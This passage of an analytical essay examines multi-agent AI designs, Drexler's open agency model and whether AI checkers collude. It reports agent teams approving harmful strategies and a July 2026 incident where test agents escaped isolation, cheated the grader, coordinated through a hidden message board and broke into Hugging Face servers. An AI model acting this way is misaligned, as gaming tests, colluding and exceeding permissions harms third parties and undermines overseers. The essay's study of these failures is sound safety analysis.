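| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis benefited from using multiple agents because its parts were largely independent. One agent could study news about regulation while another read a company's filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent tried to cover all of this in sequence and did not examine it in enough depth.

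Orchestrated teams did badly on the Minecraft tasks because each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In an orchestrated team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Orchestrated teams averaged 27.7 rounds across the study, against 7.2 for a single agent, and each message left less of a fixed budget for the task itself.

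Having agents discuss their answers as equals improved performance by 9.2 per cent on web research and 5.6 per cent on office tasks. Across all tasks and designs, though, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3 per cent. A developer who chose a team without considering the task would, on average, pay more without getting better results.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The general idea is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve, but the number is much less certain. They get it by fitting a formula in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's performance measured in standard deviations from the average. This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to 45 per cent. But the 95 per cent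 confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even holding the second coefficient fixed, the crossing point could be anywhere between −0.31 and 0.66. The interaction between P and the number of agents also loses statistical significance once they account for correlation between results on the same set of tasks.

The rule did match 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set for software repair and command-line work. But each test used only 20 tasks, so individual scores could easily be off by 20 percentage points. On average, orchestration made command-line performance worse, even though a single agent scored well below the threshold. Whether orchestration helps seems to depend more on the type of task than on the threshold.

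### Long jobs and shared mistakes

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains that researchers keep reaching opposite conclusions about teams of agents because they often hold different quantities fixed in their comparisons. Comparisons at equal budgets tend to favour one agent, while those on increasingly long jobs tend to favour several. The paper cites one group that proved a team's relative advantage grows without limit as a job gets deeper, and another that completed a million-step task without a mistake by giving each step to a separate model call.

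To have even a 50 per cent chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, a system that cannot correct its mistakes must fail on fewer than one step in 1.4 million. An agent that carries a growing history from step to step is unlikely to be that reliable. Dividing the work into very small tasks keeps the history short, and a program can compare several attempts at each task before moving on.

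Comparing attempts reduces errors only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose a model fails on 4 per cent of steps, and half of those failures come from something that every copy gets wrong. However many copies vote, the system will still fail on about 2 per cent of steps. A single agent that could cut its failure rate to 1 per cent by thinking longer would be more reliable than the group, but if it could only reach 3 per cent, a large enough group would be more reliable.

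This gives developers a reason to combine separately trained models, apart from Drexler's arithmetic about training costs. Models from different developers may share fewer mistakes, so a vote among them could remove errors that a vote among copies of one model would miss. The risk of shared mistakes is also a reason to be cautious about Bun's reviewers. Hiding the author's reasoning made them more independent, but if Claude consistently misunderstood some feature of Rust, all of them could have missed the same bug.

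### How many agents

Even on suitable tasks, adding agents eventually becomes counterproductive. In Kim and colleagues' tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the number of rounds grew faster than team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams building web applications. Token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination overhead grew.

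Although the second result gives a low figure for each agent, customers pay for the total number of tokens, which kept rising as teams grew. Eight agents might still be worth the extra cost if they finish sooner or produce a better application, but token counts don't measure speed or quality.

Sumner's 64 instances far exceeded both limits. They could work in parallel because they rarely needed to communicate. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, a workflow sorted them by file, and each instance could work through its own list. The instances interfered with one another mainly when they shared a folder and a machine. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding offered fewer opportunities for parallel work than research did. This is probably still true of ordinary coding, but translating a large program file by file is an exception.

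### Mixing different models

Almost all these experiments compare one general model with several copies of it, so they test modular roles rather than the modular models on which Drexler's economic argument depends. Kim and colleagues did run a small test of mixed teams, with 13 combinations of stronger and weaker models on web research. Orchestrated mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed their answers as equals scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

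In the mixed teams, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator directing strong subagents even beat an all-strong team. This fits poorly with Drexler's picture of a large coordinator passing most of the work to small models. It also suggests that, at least for web research, developers who put their best model in charge of cheaper ones may sometimes get better results by reversing the roles.

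However, the weaker models in this test were cheaper general models that were not specialized for the tasks. Drexler expects small models to do well because each one is highly specialized in its own field. In a pilot test in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a single model matched an automatically designed workflow that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but both of those are also small general models. The paper treats how to build teams that make good use of different models as an open problem.

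None of these researchers aimed to test the services framework. The tasks they used all had an end, so the results don't show whether a single agent is more likely than a team to develop open-ended goals. A team could also have benefits that a success rate does not measure, such as giving people more points at which to inspect the work.

### Shah's prediction

Shah expected integrated systems to displace modular ones as data and computing power increased. The experiments support him for single tasks of moderate length in which each step depends on the one before. On these tasks, one capable model generally matches or beats a team with the same budget. Financial analysis, which splits into independent parts, is the clear exception. Every team design did much better on it than a single agent. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that teams help less as models improve, so developers who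 split a task among several agents today may find that the next model does it better alone.

Larger jobs are harder to reconcile with his prediction, because people attempt more as models improve. Sumner would not have asked a 2024 model to port half a million lines of code. When a later model made that worth trying, he ran about 64 instances at once on a job that would have taken one instance far too long. Kim and colleagues' tests used at most nine agents.

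Integration has therefore advanced furthest inside the model, where a single trained network now does work that once needed separate systems for language, planning and programming. Programs still divide work among copies of that network, perhaps more than before. Ngo objected in 2019 that systems would do worse if people had to specify their modules. Dynamic workflows partly avoid this objection because a general model can choose a new way to divide each job.

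## The move from services to open agencies

In 2019, Drexler's main reassurance about agents was that nobody needed to build them. By 2023 he thought people probably would, and anyone could already get a general language model to play the part of an agent by asking it to. So he argued instead that people could divide up an agent's work, which is to hold a goal, make plans, choose one and carry it out. They could give these jobs to separate systems, keep some for themselves and inspect what passes from one system to the next.

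This also helps with the problem Wei Dai raised in 2019, that a planner with a strict time limit can still produce a dangerous plan. It therefore matters a great deal who reads the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Where goals and plans sit

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler contrasts a unitary agent with what he calls an open agency.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and by default they include gaining power | In the prompts that people give to several planning models |
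| Plans | Inside the agent, where people may be unable to read them | Written out, so that separate systems can compare and evaluate them |
| Actions | The agent acts, possibly to overcome opposition | Various task-oriented agents each take small steps |
| Control | People confront a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors report results, which guide changes to the plan |

The design comes from the way people use language models. Someone who gives a model the same prompt several times gets different answers and throws most of them away. Drexler thinks planning can work the same way. A plan that nobody selects has no effect, and a model that gets its goal from a prompt can get a different goal from the next prompt.

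One reader complained that Drexler had made unitary agents look worse than they need to be, and the table does compare a bad agent with a well-run agency. A single agent, like an agency, could write out its plans and wait for approval. Drexler also assumes that the agency's planning models have no preference about which plan is chosen, though he concedes in a footnote that language models can simulate characters that threaten people and talk of conquering the world.

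The design divides work among roles, but Drexler says explicitly that a large model of any capability could fill any or all of them. He also has no objection to unitary agents for narrow jobs that need fast decisions, such as driving. Open agencies are for long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

By January 2026 he was calling the same pattern "agency architectures". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he presents it as the way people already run large projects. Planning teams produce alternatives, managers choose, departments do bounded work within a budget, and reviewers report problems. Institutions organised this way have sent spacecraft to the Moon, even though no one person understands a whole spacecraft.

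The later version has humans choose among plans with help from AI advisers, while the 2023 post says only that various mechanisms help with the selection. Drexler also became more confident. In 2023 he thought separate roles could make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. In the overview he writes that no component is critical and that the choice between limiting AI's abilities and relying on its alignment "dissolves". He reports no trial of such an organisation that would explain his greater confidence, which depends partly on his claim that the components will not collude.

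### Planning a city's flood defences

Suppose a riverside city has £600 million for flood defences. It wants protection against every flood up to the size that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year.

In an open agency, officials would give this brief to several planning models. Each might propose a different plan, such as higher walls, a barrier at the river mouth, reservoirs upstream, or moving 2,000 homes off the lowest ground. Because the models compete, one that leaves out a cheap option risks losing to one that includes it.

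Other models then criticise the proposals. One runs each of them through a river simulation and finds that higher walls would push water into a town downstream. Another checks the costs. A third questions the brief itself, because a 1 per cent annual chance adds up. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood that is too big for the defences is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

A stricter standard of 0.5 per cent a year would reduce this to about 14 per cent, but it would cost more. The city council decides how much risk to accept, because that depends on what residents want and better modelling of the river won't settle it. The council keeps its standard and chooses the reservoirs, along with some lower walls.

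Bounded systems now do the work. One designs a single stretch of embankment within a fixed budget, another schedules the contractors, and a third opens and closes the reservoir gates within limits set by engineers. The gate controller can be a small unitary agent because it has to react quickly and can do little else.

Separate monitors compare the results with the plan. After the first winter, they report that the river peaked 30 centimetres higher than the simulation predicted. The council halts work on the walls and asks for new proposals. It can also change the standard it set at the start.

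If a planning model favoured walls for some hidden reason, its plan would still have to beat the rival proposals, pass the simulation and win the council's approval. The plan might get through anyway if everyone relied on the same faulty river data, because inspectors only catch mistakes they can recognise.

### The same job in an agent product

The officials could instead give the whole brief to a typical agent product. It would read the city's reports, generate some options and dismiss most of them as it reasoned. It would simulate one or two, write up its choice and check its own work. If it had access to email, it could also start contacting contractors.

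| Step | Open agency | Typical agent product |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The council | The user, with the model filling any gaps |
| Proposing | Several competing models | One model |
| Criticising | Models that did not write the proposals | The same model |
| Choosing | The council, with AI advice | The same model, unless the user asks for options |
| Acting | Bounded systems with separate budgets | The same model, within its permissions and spending cap |
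| Monitoring | Separate systems that report to the council | The same model, plus any outside tests |
| Revising | The council, using new proposals | The same model, until it judges the job finished |

One model now does most of the steps. The council loses the most at the step where an option is chosen. If the model dismissed the idea of moving homes because it assumed residents would object, the council might never learn that this was the cheapest option. The reason might be recorded in a long log, but an official would have to know to look for it.

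Merging the steps also makes the product convenient. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that users may be unable to specify every plan and sub-goal in advance, especially when they are uncertain about the situation, so they give the system an end goal and let it work out the rest. Models in an open agency also work out sub-goals, but someone else sees them before anything happens.

Adding subagents separates the roles only partly. A lead model can start several critics, but it writes their instructions and decides what to do with their answers. Sumner's port of Bun used an ordinary agent product but came closer to an open agency, because it had separate reviewers and a person made the final decision. The products allow Drexler's design, but users have to set it up themselves.

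### Speed and drift

One reader of the 2023 post thought an open agency would be too slow to stop a hostile AI and perhaps too expensive for ordinary work. Another replied that people need not take part in every decision, because 10 or 20 models could evaluate the options and check one another. That reader thought the system could run in real time with perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computation. The first reader had assumed that humans would make the choices, and withdrew the objection.

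That answer removes the delay by removing the people, which is the pressure Gwern described. Suppose the flood project takes ten years, including three months while the council decides. Leaving out the council would save 2.5 per cent of the time. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the project would take just under 15 months, and the council would account for a fifth of it. Concrete and earthworks will probably not speed up that much, so flood defences are an easier case for Drexler than software.

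Another reader argued in the comments on *The Open Agency Model* that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. The reader added that the goals of corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can be very hard to change, so dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it easy to redirect. The city's planners and monitors might all benefit from a project that keeps growing. Drexler says AI systems can fill these roles without the personal ambitions people bring to them. That would help, but if a city keeps renewing the systems whose projects grow, it will select for systems that are good at expanding projects.

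Someone also asked what the model adds to giving an organisation AI tools, and nobody in the discussion gave a very good answer. The best answer is probably that an organisation can learn from the model which jobs to keep separate. A company that buys one excellent agent will be tempted to let the agent write a plan, approve it and report on how it went.

### Dalrymple's design relies on proof

The name "open agency" causes some confusion. Drexler and David Dalrymple rely on very different safeguards, but the reference page *Open Agency Architecture* on the forum LessWrong describes a single proposal by them and others. Dalrymple, who worked with Drexler in Oxford and writes online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022.

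His design treats learning how the world works, planning, and acting in real time as separate tasks. People state what they want in the world model's formal language. He cites as a precedent MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

Drexler wants good critics to judge a plan, whereas Dalrymple wants a computer to prove things about it. The world model is a whole set of possible models, P, which he hopes is wide enough to include something close to reality. Roughly, a policy π passes only if it is safe enough under every model in the set:

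min over p in P of p(harm stays within limits | π) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the largest chance of failure that people will accept. Suppose three river models put the annual chance of water overtopping the city's defences at 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 per cent, and the limit is 1 per cent. The average is 0.97 per cent, so the plan would pass an ordinary test based on averages. It fails Dalrymple's because one of the models exceeds the limit.

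Nobody would have to trust the AI that helps find the proof, because a separate algorithm checks the result. A bad suggestion can waste computing time but cannot make a false proof pass. This is a stronger safeguard than a panel of critics, which a persuasive planner might fool.

But the proof applies only to the model. If every river model leaves out the same blocked culvert, the city can still flood despite the proof. Dalrymple therefore assumes that researchers can build a world model that people understand and that is accurate enough for the job. He also assumes that they can write a formal list of conditions that make catastrophe unlikely, and check policies against it soon enough to beat less careful developers. He found these assumptions plausible and thought that if one failed, people would notice before deployment, so the project would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

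Dalrymple's aim was also much larger than Drexler's examples suggest. The finished system was meant to end the period in which AI might destroy humanity, and its top-level policy might run for decades. A reader called this far too ambitious and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note that his Safeguarded AI research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, had largely superseded the draft. He no longer uses "open agency architecture" as the name of his own proposal, but he still considers the new programme an example of one.

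### Does one part still contain the whole problem?

Soares had already given a reason to doubt such designs in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Responding to Drexler's earlier work, he expected that dividing AI into services would either lose whatever makes intelligence powerful, leaving the separate parts too weak to matter, or leave one part with enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem.

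When a reader raised this objection, Dalrymple accepted that one part, the planner, would be that intelligent, and said that formal specifications and checks would point it at the right objective. He also accepted that he was avoiding the central problem, if that problem was to build a system humanity could happily defer to forever. He called his design a compromise and said he wanted it because time seemed short and theory was not advancing fast enough.

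Another commenter thought Soares's problem was less ambitious than that. To this commenter, the hard part was building a system that comes to understand things people don't, well enough to do something impressive, without killing them. The commenter guessed that the system would gain this understanding while learning its world model, before anyone checked a plan. Dalrymple answered that this stage would mostly organise existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which the planner does and the checks therefore cover.

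That answer states clearly where the danger is, which matters because a commenter had warned that proposals like this can become a shell game. A critic who asks about the dangerous ability in one part is told that another part handles it, and never finds the part that does.

Drexler, too, replied that his argument against collusion had never assumed that the parts must have limited intelligence, and his 2023 post allows for very capable models in every role. So neither man tries to make the system safe by keeping its parts weak. Dalrymple relies on a checker that cannot be persuaded, while Drexler relies on competition, criticism and limited authority.

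Soares seems right that having somebody else carry out a very capable planner's plans does not make the planner trustworthy. This matters less for tasks that people understand well. Engineers understand walls and reservoirs, so they have a chance of catching a hidden flaw in a flood plan, but a plan based on science that only the planner understands might not face any serious scrutiny. A summary in the comments on Dalrymple's post raises a similar worry about proofs, which is that an AI able to find a policy that satisfies the theorem can also look for unintended ways to satisfy it.

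The products built since then support Soares on one point, because their successful components are general models, so developers have not avoided the problem he raised by keeping every component narrow. But those models do a lot of useful work in bounded roles even though their alignment is far from perfect, as Drexler expected. This is only modest evidence against Soares, because the models are much weaker than the systems that worried him.

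### Which parts of agency come apart

Both designs assume that agency divides cleanly. An essay on decomposing agency, posted on two forums in July 2024, examines that assumption. It credits Drexler as a major inspiration and lists four things an agent needs: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan. For example, someone making tea wants a cup of tea, has hands, knows where the kettle is and decides to go downstairs.

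People already divide these roles. A client with a goal asks a consultant for a plan. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals. In the flood example, the council sets the goals, river gauges and simulations provide most of the understanding, models produce the plans, and contractors do the building.

The essay objects to assuming that AI agents will be indivisible because people are. Drexler holds a similar position. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism one of the cornerstones of Drexler's view. But the essay expresses more doubt than Drexler does about whether dividing an agent works well. Passing context between parts adds overhead, and some abilities may be naturally hard to separate. If so, parts that developed together could outperform parts joined later. Orchestrated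 teams did poorly on Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, which gives this worry some support, at least for jobs whose steps depend closely on one another.

Planning and goals may be the hardest pair to separate. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, so it is possible to plan for someone else's goal. But the essay acknowledges that developers who train a strong general planner might accidentally give it goals of its own. That would seriously damage an open agency, because the proposals would then come from a planner with a stake in the outcome.

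About a year later, one of the essay's authors was glad to have written it but said it raised far more questions than it answered, and admitted to not having got much further with them. The author had found it most useful for avoiding confused assumptions. That assessment seems fair. The essay shows that the parts of agency can be separated in principle, but an engineer would also want to know the drawbacks of separating them, and nobody had an answer.

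### General ability in a network of agents

Google DeepMind researchers later considered a network of agents that nobody had designed as a whole. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

In their example, one agent has to produce a financial report. It sends a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines their work. None of the agents could have written the report alone. With enough agents and a good way to find the right one for each job, the network might be able to do almost anything.

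The resemblance to Drexler's 2019 model is obvious, and Tomašev and colleagues briefly cite his report as one of four precedents for the idea of a distributed AGI. They do not mention his open agency model, even though much of their paper is about organising many agents safely.

Drexler found it reassuring that a collection of services could be general, because nobody would then need a general agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that the collection could become general without anyone noticing, perhaps suddenly, if someone introduced a better orchestrator. They want monitors to look for clusters of agents whose joint abilities jump while the agents accumulate resources.

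Their remedy is a controlled market in which each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and would register for particular roles, which would determine the tools and data it could use. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity became erratic. They think such a system "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, since regulators can monitor transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

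Drexler would probably agree with that, but Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind add that every agent in the market must also be aligned individually. Drexler claims in his overview that the right structure can produce reliable results without reliable components. The DeepMind team treats structure as one of several layers of protection and expects any layer to fail sometimes. Their position is more cautious, and neither work shows that the extra caution is unnecessary.

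They say much less about deliberately planned, city-sized projects, because they expect developers who build a modular AGI on purpose to think about safeguards as they go. Part of their argument is also out of date. They noted that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the length of task that Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. The more a single agent can do, the less reason there is to expect general ability to appear first in a network. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a later proposal for separating powers among agents, takes up the patchwork idea but plans for general ability to appear first in either a single agent or a network. It also warns that checking each agent separately leaves a gap, since agents may behave differently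 when they delegate to one another.

### Extension or retreat

Open agency can reasonably be seen as an extension of the services framework. Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute already has a heading in its contents on how service-centred architectures can help with alignment, and it recommended using AI systems to check one another. But it said little about what happens between receiving a request and carrying it out, a gap Dai noticed almost immediately. The open agency model fills that gap with rival plans, critics and a decision by people. The timing also supports this view, since Drexler published the model in February 2023, before GPT-4 and well before the agent products, and so was not responding to their success.

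However, Drexler gave up the limits on what each component could do, which had provided much of the reassurance in 2019. In an open agency, the system translating the flood plan for residents may be the same model that wrote the plan. Safety then depends on the instructions, permissions and information people give the model, which are easier to change than what it knows.

The argument that people would choose to build such systems has also weakened. Bounded services were expected to win because they were cheaper and did everything customers needed. In 2023 Drexler still said that merging planning, decisions, work and auditing into one opaque process would be costly and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. That seems wrong for jobs that last minutes or hours, since customers pay for agent products that merge these steps and evidently find them simpler. His claim remains plausible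 for factories and flood defences, where separate approval and auditing are normal and often required by law.

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of these arguments, separates the question of whether advanced AI will be agentic by default from whether it will seek power by default. In 2019 Drexler gave reasons not to worry about either. In his later work on open agency, he concedes much of the first point and concentrates on the second, proposing that AI can plan and act without any one system having both the motive and the authority to take control.

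The open-agency model therefore extends Drexler's safety argument but retreats from his forecast. A city that wants an open agency must decide to build one and pay for the extra models, and its officials must still read the proposals even when a single agent could have finished the work sooner. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that keeping dangerous agents in check might take more human coordination than people can manage. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful sellers may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful sellers charge more, but admit this is hard to arrange when nobody can reliably estimate the risks of a complex task beforehand.

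## Whether separate AI systems keep one another in check

Drexler's confidence in open agencies depends partly on his claim that AI systems assigned to check one another will not conspire. In 2019 he had only a theoretical argument for this. There is now also some evidence, from experiments on teams of AI agents and from two reports on an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

### Why Drexler expects collusion to fail

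Drexler restated the argument in January 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He assumes that each AI system might deceive people whenever it suits its purposes. If several systems check another's answer, a lie succeeds only if they all support it, and each has to count on the rest not to expose it. Drexler thinks designers can make supporting the lie a losing strategy even for entirely self-interested systems, so that people can trust the combined system more than any of its parts.

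Most of Drexler's conditions come from the 2019 report. There should be many systems, with different histories and opposed roles, and the deception should work only if all of them take part. Each should make a single decision without seeing what the others do, because systems that decide repeatedly and see one another's decisions can build trust. Each should also know little about its own situation and the others'. The 2025 list adds that information should pass between systems only through a few channels the designers have chosen.

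A simple calculation shows why the conditions depend on one another. Suppose one honest report is enough to expose a bad plan, and each checker has a 10 per cent chance of reporting honestly. If the checkers decide independently, ten of them will expose the plan about 65 per cent of the time, and fifty will expose it more than 99 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many there are.

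Having more agents can even help conspirators when an attack doesn't need every agent to take part. If an attack takes 20 participants and one agent in ten is willing, a pool of 50 agents will supply about 5, which is too few, while a pool of 1,200 will supply about 120.

Drexler also considers systems so capable that they could coordinate without communicating, because each would work out that the others exist and reason as it does. He argued in 2019 that such systems would also work out that some of the others were unlike them and had been set against them, which would make a conspiracy look risky. That is a fair answer only if the designers have built systems that differ.

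He thinks they would want to anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics produce better answers. But his argument is about "oracles", systems that only answer questions, though in 2025 he added that the answers may include plans. An agent with tools might be able to change the arrangement meant to restrain it.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of well-behaved agents also behaves well. Most of the lead authors are at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its Claude models.

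They built a consultancy of AI agents, with managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and gave it ten business problems. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits, which a real lender had tried to do through discriminatory lending. They also gave the same problems to a single agent running the same model. Another model then graded the proposals, once for business value and once for how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude to follow.

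With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisation, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because single agents refused more often, and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. But the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that completed the task. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

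Two software tasks gave similar results without relying on a grader's opinion. In one, agents built a system to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. Teams got more views by recommending more misinformation. In the other, agents decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, with treatment costing eight times as much as discharge. Teams cut costs by missing more cases.

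Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and the agents doing those parts, though not conspiring, mostly ignored what the whole proposal would do to people. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles did raise concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it without comment, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

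These results do not directly contradict Drexler's argument, because the agents ran the same model and shared a goal, and he asks for different models with opposed goals. But they show that checks can also fail when agents simply go along with one another. His argument largely leaves this out and focuses on systems that have a reason to deceive people.

They also show that a dissenter needs some power. Drexler wants one dissenting system to be enough to stop a conspiracy. In the consultancy, a dissenter could refuse to contribute, but the proposal went ahead anyway. An open agency would have to give dissenters a veto, or a channel to the people in charge that the other agents could not block.

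Drexler's advice on information may make this problem worse. He recommends giving each system only what it needs for its own task, partly because systems that know little about the wider situation will find it harder to conspire. But the agents with narrow tasks overlooked the harm, while the single agents, which saw the whole problem, always considered the ethics. It is probably best to keep most workers' information narrow and show the full plan to critics who can block it. Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap.

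A newer model closed most of the gap on some tasks. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's, with all scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

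On news recommendations, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, so the ethics gap between working alone and working in a team stayed the same. Where that gap nearly disappeared, the teams' business advantage nearly disappeared too, which suggests that much of the advantage came from being willing to propose harmful things.

Shen and colleagues also did not find the general pattern in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow instructions such as the email format. The results therefore do not show that teams of agents always behave worse. For the consultancy, the researchers sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on who reported to whom.

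### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack involved far more agents, and nobody had intended them to form a team. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what they did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's.

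OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

On 8 July, one of the agents found a way to leave messages in an internal system that all the agents used to get software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

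The agents divided up the work much as an organisation would. One agent, which had taken over a file of notes from the agent that started the message board, handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little time left.

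The agents spent most of this effort deceiving the program that marked the test. They had worked out the right answers within hours, but they believed the program would also check how they got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day.

The same project led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where the agents hoped to find records showing how the marking worked. Between 11 and 13 July the attackers, about 700 in all, ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but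 wanted to help what they called their "peers".

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes at least one agent that called another agent's activity malicious and declined to take part, though its refusal did not stop the attack. A reader of the forum version wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it.

### Drexler's conditions in July 2026

METR and OpenAI wrote their reports to explain the incident, not to test a theory about AI services, so applying Drexler's conditions to it requires interpretation. The reports contain enough detail to check each condition.

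| What makes collusion harder | What the reports show |
|---|---|
| Many systems, all of them needed | There were many agents, but the attack did not need all of them. |
| Different models and histories | Absent. About 95 per cent ran one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. |
| Opposed tasks | Absent. Nearly all had tasks from the same test and wanted to get past the same marking program. |
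| Limited communication | Intended, but the isolation failed. |
| Single decisions that others cannot see | Absent. Agents made long series of decisions and posted their results for others to use. |
| Little shared knowledge of the situation | Absent once they had the message board. |

The agents ran the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of that training took place while agents were using an earlier unauthorised message board, which had appeared in May. The model may have learned during that training that other agents were worth looking for, but METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

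Drexler's defenders can therefore say that his argument predicts the incident. Nobody had assigned any of the agents to stop the others. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

I think this defence succeeds for the argument as Drexler stated it, but it gives less support to his belief that the conditions are easy to arrange, which he based partly on the nature of digital systems. OpenAI had tried to arrange one of those conditions, isolation, and several others depended on it. Once the agents could talk to one another, they could see one another's decisions, share what they knew and settle on a common aim. They didn't need to break in anywhere for the first message board, because they used access that OpenAI had given them for getting software.

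The incident also weakens his claim that developers would create these conditions for their own practical reasons. Developers have good commercial reasons to do the opposite. Products that divide work among subagents need models that cooperate readily, and running one model in every role is simpler than maintaining several. A company that wants agents to check one another may have to train some of them to be much less helpful to the others.

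Another difficulty is that the game theory explains why a selfish system would avoid a risky conspiracy, but some of these agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Both the incident and the experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that excessive willingness to cooperate is a more immediate problem in current models than secret selfish plans. Giving agents opposed roles might still help, if they actually oppose one another when asked to cooperate.

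### Bounded tasks without a reachable end

Critics of the services framework can also cite these agents against Drexler's 2019 argument that a system with a bounded task would gain nothing from grabbing resources. Each agent had a bounded task and took passwords, control of servers and private data to complete it.

The impossible tasks explain much of this. A translator finishes when it has translated the text, but an agent that cannot finish its task has no natural place to stop. If its developer has also trained it to keep trying, it will consider increasingly strange methods until its time runs out. Drexler's limits on time and resources are meant to cover such cases. They seem to have had some effect here, since activity on the message board fell sharply after many runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended at once.

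But the time limit on each agent did not apply to the material it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had stored and used it to regain administrator access to the shared software system. Because later runs could continue the work of earlier ones, the effort as a whole was less bounded than any single run.

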